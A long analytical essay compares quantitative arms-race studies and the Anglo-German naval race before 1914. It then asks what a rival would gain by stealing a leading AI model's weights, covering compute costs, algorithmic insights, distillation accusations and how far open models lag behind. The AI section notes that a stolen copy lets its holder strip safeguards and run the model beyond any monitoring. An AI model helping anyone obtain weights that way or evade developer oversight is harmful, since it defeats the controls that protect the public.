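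Wallace took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked how fast both sides' military spending had been growing beforehand. He multiplied the two growth rates and counted any product above 90 as an arms race. Two countries reach that threshold if each increases its spending by about 9.5 per cent a year. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 per cent) and three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

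In 1983 Paul Diehl objected that Wallace had split large wars into pairs of countries, so the world wars appeared many times as if they were separate events. Wallace had also multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so one country arming very quickly could produce an "arms race" with a rival that was hardly arming. Diehl merged the duplicated disputes and counted an arms race only when both countries had increased their spending by at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years. Only three of the 12 disputes that met this test ended in war, and ten of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up.

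Susan Sample revisited the disagreement in 1997 by comparing different measures of an arms build-up. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars when both sides had been arming, so the link did not depend entirely on Wallace's choices. She also found that nuclear weapons made a large difference. In a 2002 article that included smaller countries, the link held before the Second World War but not after it.

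All these studies began with disputes, so their results may reflect a selection effect, as Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) point out in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. If arming deters a rival from starting a dispute, that case is missing from the data. In an invented example, 100 pairs of countries are racing, and five of them have disputes, four of which end in war. Another 100 pairs are not racing, and 60 of them have disputes, six of which end in war. Racing looks far more dangerous if we count only the disputes, because 80 per cent of the racing pairs' disputes end in war, compared with 10 per cent of the others'. But it looks slightly safer when we count all the pairs, because the racing pairs fight four wars and the others fight six.

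Gibler and his co-authors avoided this by starting with pairs of countries that regarded each other as rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. They looked for arms races among these rivals between 1816 and 1993 and checked what followed. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to fight wars, even after allowing for other differences between them. This is better evidence than Wallace's, but it still cannot show that the weapons caused the wars, because governments arm faster when they expect trouble, and that expectation is hard to measure.

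The Anglo-German race, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* lists as a classic example, also fits these definitions less well than one might expect. The two naval budgets did not surge together. From 1906–07 to 1909–10 Germany's grew by about 19 per cent a year and Britain's by about 3. Over the next two years Britain's grew by about 12 per cent a year and Germany's by about 5. Wallace's multiplication gives 56 for the first period and 59 for the second, both well short of 90. These figures are not adjusted for inflation and cover only naval spending, whereas Wallace used total military spending. The surge just before the war was in land forces, so a study that classes 1914 as a war after an arms race may provide more evidence about armies than about dreadnoughts.

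### France in 1858–61

Two other naval contests brought Britain close to equality with a rival and did not lead to war. They were chosen because they were peaceful, so they cannot show how often near-equality is safe, but they show that it is not enough to cause a war.

In March 1858 France began building Gloire, the first ocean-going battleship with iron armour. An official British inquiry that year found that Britain and France each had 29 steam-powered wooden battleships, all of which the new ship threatened to make obsolete. Relations between the two countries were also bad. In January Italian conspirators had tried to kill the French emperor, Napoleon III, with bombs they had prepared in England, and in 1859 fears of a French invasion led thousands of British civilians to join volunteer rifle units.

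France completed the sea-going ironclad Gloire in August 1860. Britain's reply, HMS Warrior, was larger and had an iron hull instead of a wooden one, but it was not ready until the autumn of 1861. For about a year France had the only sea-going ironclad in the world. By the end of 1861 each country had built or ordered about fifteen.

Even so, the two governments signed a trade treaty in January 1860, and their armies fought on the same side in China later that year. Britain then pulled ahead because it had much more industry. Bairoch estimates that Britain had about 20 per cent of world manufacturing in 1860 and France about 8 per cent.

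Both older theories can explain this case. A balance-of-power theorist would say that the two navies deterred each other, and Organski would say that France was never near Britain's total strength. The case fits less well with the view that losing a lead in the decisive weapon is dangerous in itself, since Britain lost its lead during an invasion scare and responded by building ships. But France led by a single ship, and Britain knew it could catch up within a year or two.

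### The United States by 1922

The American case involved a much larger shift. US total output passed Britain's in the 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers, enough to challenge the Royal Navy's first place. After the First World War, Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion and could not afford to outbuild it. In March 1920 the Admiralty announced that the Royal Navy would be no smaller than any other, which meant accepting equality with the United States.

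The two countries made this official in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. Britain and the United States would eventually have 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They agreed to scrap many ships they had built or begun, and to start almost no new ones for ten years. Britain had insisted on a 60 per cent lead over Germany a decade earlier, but it now gave up its lead over a much richer country without going to war.

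Power transition theory attributes the peace to American satisfaction with the existing order. This is plausible, but it is easy to decide afterwards that a country that did not fight must have been satisfied. Bargaining theory points to the growth of American benefits along with American power, which can be checked. Britain gave the Americans much of what they wanted before they had a fleet to match its own. In 1896, under American pressure, it agreed to submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. In 1901 it accepted that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America alone, and in 1903 it accepted a ruling on the Alaskan border that largely favoured the Americans.

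The treaty also made promises easier to believe. Each side could see whether the other had scrapped its battleships, and a government that cheated would have needed years to build new ones, giving its rival time to start building too. Britain and Germany could have had the same protection in 1912, but Germany wanted British neutrality in a European war in return. The Americans asked Britain for no comparable promise, although they did want it to end its alliance with Japan. Britain also didn't need to keep the American fleet away from its coasts as it did the German fleet across the North Sea.

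Equality did not end the rivalry. The treaty had set no limit on the number of cruisers, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 broke down because the British wanted many small ones and the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones. They settled the dispute in London in 1930.

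## From the naval race to August 1914

The war of 1914 grew out of a crisis in the Balkans. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France two days later. The German army's only plan for such a war was to defeat France first by marching through Belgium. Britain and the other great powers had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in a treaty of 1839.

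Nobody was arguing about battleships during those weeks. The race could still have helped cause the war if it led to a clash at sea, or made British ministers more willing to fight Germany or German leaders more willing to take risks.

### The fleets themselves

The two navies probably came closest to fighting in the summer of 1911, during the Moroccan crisis. Churchill recalled that on 25 July Grey, who had just seen the German ambassador, told him that Germany might attack the British fleet at any moment. The Admiralty sent warnings, but no attack came.

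Relations then improved. According to Skold, by 1914 the two countries had reached something like a détente, and Grey had mediated to stop the Balkan wars of 1912–13 from spreading. Britain and Germany also drafted agreements on Portugal's African colonies and on a German railway to Baghdad. On the day of the Sarajevo murder, four British dreadnoughts were visiting Kiel as guests of the German navy. The détente had limits, because the two governments had stopped discussing the size of the German fleet and had never settled what Britain would do if Germany attacked France.

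One member of the Cabinet, the colonial secretary Lewis Harcourt, did fear a clash at sea. He kept a private record of the crisis, which Young edited as *Lewis Harcourt’s Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*. On 26 July Harcourt told Asquith that if the German fleet entered the Channel to attack France, Churchill was capable of sending the British fleet against it without asking the Cabinet. Asquith dismissed the idea. By 29 July Churchill had moved his ships to their war stations, and Harcourt was sending telegrams to stop colonial ports from searching German vessels, in case a search led to an incident. No such clash or incident occurred before Britain declared war. Harcourt deeply distrusted Churchill, so he may have exaggerated the danger, which in any case arose only after the crisis on land had begun.

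### Suspicion at the Foreign Office

The best-known statement of British suspicion is the *Eyre Crowe memo*, which Crowe wrote for Grey in January 1907. He offered two explanations of German policy. Either Germany was deliberately trying to dominate Europe and the seas, or it had no clear plan and was extending its trade and influence wherever it could. He saw an obvious flaw in the first theory, because a government with such a plan would have kept Britain friendly until it was ready to strike, and Germany had done nearly the opposite. He complained that for twenty years it had behaved like a blackmailer, picking colonial quarrels and collecting concessions.

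Crowe then argued that Britain didn't need to decide which theory was right. An unplanned expansion could turn into a planned one at any time, and a Germany that had drifted into dominating Europe would be as dangerous as one that had intended to. He also wrote that under either theory Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford. If so, Britain could not tell from the fleet which theory was true, and German assurances could not have eased his concerns much.

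The fleet did matter to Crowe because of what Germany could do with it after a victory on land. He thought a single state with both the greatest army and the greatest navy would force the rest of the world to combine against it. On this view, a French defeat was more dangerous to Britain if the winner already had a large fleet. But he did not want a confrontation over shipbuilding. He thought telling Germany what to build would only make it persevere. Instead, Britain should lay down two ships for each German one until the Germans saw the contest was hopeless. Churchill threatened to do this five years later.

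Most of the grievances Crowe listed were colonial and went back to 1884, long before Tirpitz's first navy law, so the fleet increased a distrust that already existed. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, did not share it and wrote a reply defending many of Germany's actions. He remarked that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a giant with gouty fingers and toes stretched over the globe, who screamed whenever anyone came near.

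Grey praised Crowe's memorandum and sent it to several senior ministers, but it is hard to show that it changed what they did. In a chapter published online by Flamborough Manor, the historian Geoffrey Miller says that writers have consistently overstated Crowe's influence and that Grey controlled his officials, certainly by 1911. Grey had also taken his most important step towards France a year before he read the memorandum.

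### Commitments to France

In January 1906, during an earlier crisis over Morocco, Grey allowed British and French army officers to discuss how Britain might send troops to France. Few ministers were yet worried about the German navy, so the naval race cannot explain why the talks began, though it may help explain why they continued. Most of the Cabinet learned of them only in 1911, when several ministers objected and insisted that such talks must not commit Britain to fight.

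In *The Politics of Grand Strategy* (1969), the standard study of the talks, Samuel Williamson shows that they produced a detailed plan for moving the army but no promise to use it. The naval arrangements of 1912 were harder to disown. Britain had promised only to consult France, but according to the Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Decision to Go to War, 1914*, France kept few warships along the Channel because it expected the Royal Navy to protect that coast.

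This arrangement came before the Cabinet in the last days of peace. Harcourt was trying to organise enough of its nineteen members to break up the government if it chose war, and he kept count of his supporters.

| Date | Ministers opposed to war, by Harcourt's count |
|---|---|
| 27 July | 11 including himself, and probably two more |
| 29 July | at least 10 including himself |
| 2 August, morning | 8 to 10 who would not fight over Belgium |
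| 4 August | only two, John Burns and John Morley, left the government |

On 31 July Harcourt was still sure that "this Cabinet will never join in this war". Lloyd George had reported that bankers and manufacturers were horrified by the idea, and Grey had said he would tell Cambon, the French ambassador, that British opinion would not support taking part.

Ministers made their first commitment on Sunday 2 August, and it concerned the German fleet. That morning Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, begged Asquith not to side with France. According to *Asquith’s notes, 2 August 1914* (From the Heart of Europe), Asquith replied that Germany could probably keep Britain out if it did not invade Belgium or send its fleet into the Channel against the unprotected French coast. The Cabinet then met for almost three hours and came close to splitting. Grey said he must be able to assure Cambon that the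 Royal Navy would stop a German attack on the French coast, and the others agreed with some difficulty. Burns announced that he must resign.

Afterwards some of the anti-war ministers felt tricked. Lord Beauchamp told his friends over lunch that Grey had "jockeyed" them, and John Simon thought they should all have resigned with Burns. Harcourt disagreed because he thought keeping a German fleet and German troops off the French side of the Channel was a British interest, not because he felt any obligation to France.

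The next day Grey defended the promise in the House of Commons. He said France's northern and western coasts were "absolutely undefended" and asked what France was to do with its Mediterranean fleet if Britain said nothing (Grey, 1914, *Sir Edward Grey's speech on the eve of war*). If France brought those ships home, Britain would be exposed in the Mediterranean, because it no longer kept a fleet there that could face a combination of enemies alone. Churchill had accepted that weakness in 1912 to have more ships against Germany, so the naval race had left Britain and France dependent on each other's fleets.

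But the promise did not bring Britain into the war. Shortly before Grey spoke, he heard that Germany would leave the northern French coast alone if Britain stayed neutral. In the text printed in The Lonsdale Battalion's *Great Speeches of the War*, he told the Commons that this was far too narrow an offer and turned to Belgium as the more serious consideration. If the coast had been the only issue, the two governments could probably have settled it that day.

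### Belgium and the balance of power

On the morning of 2 August, Harcourt's group agreed not to go to war for a "mere violation" of Belgian territory. Over lunch they decided that they would tolerate German troops crossing Belgium, but would treat a lasting threat to its independence, such as an occupation, as a danger to Britain. By that evening the Cabinet as a whole had accepted that a substantial violation of Belgian neutrality would oblige Britain to act.

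At seven o'clock the same evening, Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to let German troops through or be treated as an enemy. Grey told the Commons of the ultimatum and Belgium's refusal on 3 August (Hansard, 1914). The troops crossed the border the following morning. Simon and Beauchamp withdrew their resignations, Harcourt stayed in office, and Britain was at war by midnight.

Zara Steiner and Keith Neilson, in *Britain and the Origins of the First World War* (2003), think that Belgium allowed reluctant Liberals to support the war, whereas Grey wanted it to keep Germany from defeating France and dominating the Continent. There is good evidence for both claims. Grey told the Commons that Britain had made no binding commitments to France or Russia, and that its vital interest was to keep one power from controlling the whole of western Europe, according to American Diplomacy's *Foreign Secretary's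 Speech to House of Commons World War I* (2014). Asquith's notes of 2 August listed six considerations, including friendship with France, the danger of letting France be destroyed as a great power, and the duty to Belgium. Only one, that Germany must not use the Channel as a hostile base, was about the German navy.

Party politics pushed in the same direction. During the Cabinet meeting on 2 August, a letter arrived from the Conservative leaders promising to support a war. The Conversation's *More than spectators* considers this important because ministers who resigned to prevent a war could now expect the Conservatives to take office and fight it anyway. Harcourt had counted on the opposite, writing on 27 July that if his group brought down the government to stop a war, no other government could start one.

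Winning the naval race may also have made going to war seem less dangerous to Britain. On 29 July McKenna, by then home secretary, suggested that using the fleet to stop German sea trade would be a more effective response to a German attack on Belgium than sending soldiers. Grey told the Commons that Britain, protected by its navy, would suffer only a little more by fighting than by staying out. On 2 August he was still telling Cambon that no British troops would go to France. Some of these ministers thought they were choosing a mainly naval war, which Britain's lead at sea made relatively safe. They would have had more to fear if the German fleet had been as large as Britain's.

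### Losing the race

Bönker, writing in 1914-1918-online, says the naval race did not cause the decision for war. Germany had lost the race early, and diplomats had learned to work around the subject. But he thinks the defeat fed a panic among German leaders that their country was losing its place as a world power, and he calls this panic a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914.

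Some of the background fits his argument. The fleet had brought Germany few new colonies, and the government had turned back to the Continent, where a failure would be much more serious. In the spring of 1914 a spy in the Russian embassy in London told Berlin that Britain had agreed to naval talks with Russia, and Grey gave Parliament a misleading answer about them. On 7 July Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's secretary and adviser, wrote in his diary that the chancellor took these talks very seriously. Bethmann Hollweg feared they might lead to a Russian landing on Germany's Baltic coast.

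But the men who had lost the race were not the ones urging Germany to fight. Tirpitz was on holiday in Switzerland for most of July and had asked for a delay when war was discussed in 1912. Bethmann Hollweg had never cared much for the fleet. In the same diary entry he worried mostly about Russia, which he said was growing and growing and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Historians have disputed whether Riezler rewrote his July entries later, so the wording may not be exact. Disappointment overseas may have made German leaders gloomier, but their worries on land were enough to explain the gamble, so "necessary" is too strong.

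The fleet did cost the army money. Germany was spending about £11 million a year more on its navy in 1913–14 than in 1906–07, equal to roughly a tenth of its total defence spending in 1913. That money would have helped the army, but the war ministry had held back the army's growth for years, partly because it did not want more middle-class officers or recruits from the socialist cities. A larger German army might also have frightened France and Russia into enlarging theirs sooner.

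### The fear of Russia

In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways that would bring troops to the German frontier faster. The German war plan relied on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready, so it would stop working if Russia mobilised faster. This gave the German army a reason, unrelated to the naval race, to prefer an early war.

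General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had made this argument at a meeting in Berlin on 8 December 1912. A few days earlier, Haldane had warned Lichnowsky that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Wilhelm was furious and summoned Moltke, Tirpitz and two other admirals to the palace, but not the chancellor or the foreign secretary (Mental Floss, *World War I Centennial*). One of the admirals, Müller, described the meeting in his diary (Müller, 1912, *The “War Council”*).

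Wilhelm said that Austria-Hungary had to deal firmly with the Serbs, and that if Russia supported them, Germany could not avoid war. He said the fleet would have to prepare to fight Britain, using submarines against troop transports and laying mines as far as the Thames. Moltke said he thought war was inevitable, "the sooner, the better", but wanted the press to prepare the public for a war against Russia. Tirpitz replied that the navy would like to postpone a major war by a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Müller noted that the meeting had almost no results.

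Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal in June 1914, eighteen months after the meeting. War began less than two months later, and some historians have taken the meeting as evidence that German leaders planned the war. Röhl writes in *Dress rehearsal in December* that few documents on imperial Germany have caused as much of a stir as Müller's diary. But in it Müller complained that Moltke had not drawn the obvious conclusion from his own words, which was to send France or Russia an ultimatum. Germany sent no such ultimatum in the following months, and no one in Berlin could have arranged for the Archduke to be shot that June. The diary is much better evidence of what these men wanted than of a plan to start a war at a set time.

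It also shows how the navy affected the argument for war in Germany. Tirpitz asked the Kaiser to wait because he thought time was on his side, or at least that his fleet needed more of it. Moltke, whose position was getting worse, wanted to fight soon. In the spring of 1914 he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Germany had no alternative to a preventive war while it "could still more or less pass the test", as quoted in Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*. Jagow recorded this only after the war, and said he had refused. Moltke was arguing for the kind of early war that Fearon and Powell describe. Britain was not declining at sea by 1912, and no influential British leader was making Moltke's argument about the German fleet.

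### If Germany had built no fleet

If Germany had kept only the small coastal navy it had in 1898, Britain would have had no reason to fear for the French coast, and Grey could not have asked the Cabinet to approve his promise of 2 August. France and Britain might not have divided their fleets between the Channel and the Mediterranean. Many British newspaper readers would have had no particular reason to think of Germany as the enemy, and British governments might have been less careful to stay on good terms with Russia. All this would probably have made Harcourt's group larger and more determined.

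Britain's interest in Belgium was much older than the German fleet. In 1870, when Prussia and France were at war and Prussia had hardly any navy, Gladstone's Liberal government signed treaties with both, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded it. Ministers had this precedent in front of them on 29 July 1914. The Conservatives were ready to fight, and war would have looked even safer if Germany had had no battleships. Britain would probably have entered the war anyway once Germany invaded Belgium, though perhaps some days later and under a different government.

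The race might have mattered more if Germany had left Belgium alone. The Cabinet would then have been bound only by its promise about the coast, which Germany was willing to respect. Ministers would have had to decide whether to fight just to save France, and their distrust of Germany, which the fleet had greatly increased, might have tipped a very close vote. No one can test this, because the German army had no plan that avoided Belgium.

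### If Germany had been sure that Britain would fight

The evidence on this is mixed. Moltke expected Britain to be an enemy. In May 1914 he said that too many people in Berlin were hoping for a British declaration of neutrality that would never come, and he went ahead with his plans regardless. Haldane had given a clear enough warning in December 1912, and Wilhelm had responded by ordering submarines. Germany did help keep the peace that winter, but it had several reasons for doing so.

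The civilian leaders cared more about British neutrality. On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg offered to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed neutral, though he would not promise to spare its colonies. Grey thought the proposal shameful. That night the chancellor learned of a warning from Grey that Britain might not stand aside if France became involved, and within hours he was urging Vienna to accept mediation. On 1 August a mistaken report that Britain might stay neutral if Germany did not attack France led Wilhelm to tell Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible. These men might well have been more careful at the beginning of July if they had been certain that Britain would fight, but by the end of the month Austria-Hungary was already at war and Russia was mobilising.

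Grey could not have given such a warning earlier, because the Cabinet would not have supported it. On 29 July he reported that Russia thought Britain could prevent war by promising to back France, while Germany thought Britain could prevent it by promising not to. He doubted that either promise would be decisive. A firm promise might also have encouraged Russia to take more risks. Berlin was uncertain because the British government was divided over whether to fight on the Continent, and a different number of battleships would not have removed that uncertainty.

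### What historians conclude

Paul Kennedy gives the race a large place in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), but he traces the hostility to the growth of German industry, which gave Germany the means to challenge Britain. The German fleet brought that challenge into the North Sea. In his view, the two countries fought in 1914 because Britain wanted to preserve the existing order in Europe and Germany was trying to change it.

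*The Naval Route to the Abyss*, by Seligmann, Nägler and Epkenhans, mainly argues that the German challenge was real and that the Admiralty recognised it. Skold quotes their point that this recognition did not have to come to everyone at once. The book's title suggests a direct path to war. The book makes a strong case that the naval race embittered relations, but that falls short of showing that the race caused the decisions of 1914.

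Niall Ferguson and Christopher Clark both give the fleet a smaller role. In *The Pity of War* (1998), Ferguson argues that Germany had lost the naval race and could not raise enough money to win the arms race on land, so its leaders acted from weakness. He also thinks Grey exaggerated the German danger and that Britain should have stayed out of the war. Moltke's complaints about money in 1912 fit the argument about German weakness. Ferguson's judgment of British policy depends on how a victorious Germany would have treated Belgium and France, which is much harder to know. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Clark argues that Britain made its agreements with France and Russia mainly to protect its empire, rather than in response to the German fleet. His argument accounts better for Britain's decision to make the agreements than for its refusal to loosen them in 1912.

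Skold is less consistent. At one point he writes that Britain and Germany, having failed either to deter each other or to give up, continued a competition that led to war. Elsewhere he warns against claiming too much and says only that the race may have made British involvement more likely. He also cites the military historian Hew Strachan, who does not think Germany's pursuit of world power can by itself count as a cause of the war. The more cautious version is easier to defend. In the summer of 1914, the fleet was the basis for the first commitment Grey won from a divided Cabinet, but the generals in Berlin who wanted war were thinking about the Russian army.

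## What a stolen AI model would and would not transfer

Germany commissioned its first dreadnought almost three years after Britain did, and paid about as much for the ship as Britain had. A rival that copied the weights of a leading AI model would have a working system almost at once, and further copies would cost it next to nothing. It would still need computers to run the model, and the weights would not include instructions for building the next one.

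### A finished model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute, explains why a model's weights are an attractive target. A company trains a model by running an enormous amount of data through thousands of chips, and the weights hold the result of all the computing, data and research that went into it. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

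The final training run accounts for only part of a developer's spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the last run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but outside analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study. A thief would avoid paying for both the final run and the failed experiments before it.

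According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and an engineer may be able to work it out from the weights.

The thief would also escape the developer's controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that when a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and the developer can never withdraw the model. The same would be true of a stolen copy. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, treat the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies for which the American government should prepare, and warn that such a theft could seriously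 weaken the government's ability to respond. Washington could not order changes to a copy held abroad or have it switched off, as it can with an American company's model.

Denmark lost its fleet when Britain seized it in 1807, but a company that loses control of its model's weights still has the model and may not know that anyone else has it.

### Computing power

Running a stolen model on a small scale takes only a server or two, which any intelligence service could afford. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which just fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, or about one server. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, downloaded a leading Chinese model and ran it in this one-byte form on H200s and newer Nvidia chips.

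The cost of running a model rises with use. RAND puts it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Serving someone who used 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, would cost up to $18 a year. Serving 100 million such people could cost up to $1.8 billion a year, more than twenty times what the thief had saved by not training GPT-4.

Those prices are from 2024, and people now give models much longer tasks. In one of UK AISI's tests, a model tries to break into a simulated company network on its own and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The person in the last example would take 27 years to use that many. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two models from the American company Anthropic. A thief could quite easily pay for a thousand attempts, but using such a model across a whole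 economy would take large data centres.

The United States has far more of these than China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues counted about 500 of the world's largest AI computer systems and found roughly 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data are from early 2025 and cover only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose what they have. The count also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described new American rules against such rentals. It cited a Reuters report that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips.

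A stolen model would have to run on the same scarce chips as China's own models and experiments. China could certainly run it for selected military or intelligence purposes, but offering it to every Chinese company and ministry would probably take computing power away from the researchers trying to build a better one.

### Building the next one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between a model's weights and what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge used to make models. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but must train new models to benefit from a stolen insight. Because an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, some insights may be worth more than any single model. Insights are also harder to protect than weights, which are stored in one large file, because they are scattered through code, documents and people's memories.

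Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes figures that give an idea of how much methods matter. It rates models on an index that combines many tests and estimates how many calculations went into training some of them.

| Model | Released | Training calculations | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (United States) | March 2023 | 21 trillion trillion | 126 |
| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 66 trillion trillion | 150 |
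| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 6 trillion trillion | 148 |

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computing that OpenAI had used three years earlier for GPT-4, a far weaker model. Kimi K2.5 also came close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative, and better data must explain some of the difference, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Someone who had stolen GPT-4 in 2023 would have saved a great deal of money but learned little about how to make a model like Kimi K2.5.

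Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research suggesting that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, while leading developers increase the computing they use for training about fivefold each year. Together these increase effective computing about fifteenfold a year, so a thief that could not improve either would soon be far behind. To use a stolen training method, the thief also needs chips, data and engineers who understand it.

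Stolen weights could also help the thief build its next model. They reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as the RAND follow-up acknowledges, and the thief could train other models on the stolen model's answers. The model might also do some of the research. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies are using AI to speed up their work on new models. If so, a thief could use the stolen model in the same way and partly make up for its shortage of engineers. The thief would still need computing power to test the ideas the model produced, and the company it robbed would have the same model and more chips.

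### Soldiers and factories

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country may gain its advantage by spreading advanced AI through its economy, even if it didn't develop it first. On that view, a stolen model is worth little until companies and armed forces have reorganised their work around it. They make an exception for a system that suddenly and enormously increased military power, because being first to develop it could matter a great deal.

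The Chinese armed forces already have capable models that they did not need to steal. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, studied the uses of these models in a 2026 report. According to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026), the center says the leading Chinese models can now help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but high energy use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment. The center argues for tougher American policy in the report and had no reason to play down the danger. A more capable stolen model would probably face the same problems, since larger models tend to be slower and use more power.

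### What rivals are known to have taken

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking permanently. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. In both cases the weights became available to everyone, so no single rival gained much over the others. Meta released a better model for free in July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak.

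In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The files he took contained know-how about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them in data centres, but did not include a finished model.

None of these cases shows a foreign government obtaining the weights of a leading model. This is limited reassurance, because a victim might never notice that its model had been copied, and the thief would have every reason to keep quiet. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that developing the necessary security might take five years.

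American officials and companies have much more often accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. In March 2023, for example, a group at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and got a passable chatbot for a total cost of under $600. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

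OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

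These remain allegations. The companies hold the account records and have not released enough for outsiders to check who was behind the accounts or what they did with the answers. The accusers also stand to gain from the claims, since they compete with the Chinese companies or want tighter export controls. But large-scale distillation is cheap, hard to prevent and obviously useful to a company trying to catch up, so it would be surprising if none had taken place. Nobody has shown, however, that the Chinese models would be much worse without it.

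Even if every accusation is true, distillation transfers less than stealing the model would. The follower gets only a sample of the leader's answers and still needs a decent model of its own to train on them.

### How long a copied lead would last

Nobody has measured how fast a stolen model loses its value, but several groups have measured how long followers take to match leading models without access to their weights. Most of the best Chinese models have published weights and most of the best American ones do not, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

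In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. It also expressed the gap as eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so by that comparison the gap looks about twice as long.

On cyber tasks, UK AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute says its result cannot be extended to other abilities, or even to future hacking ability, because two American models from April 2026 had since made unusually large jumps. In October, a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3, Zhipu's newer model, six to seven months behind on cyber.

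CAISI tends to estimate a longer lag. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own paper reported a lag of three to six months.

One reason for the disagreement is that developers can prepare for public tests, and the questions can end up in the training data. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent when CAISI tested it on a well-known public set of programming problems, close to the 81 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests more widely and concluded that public tests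 understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers may run open models on outside services that make them perform worse, which would exaggerate the difference.

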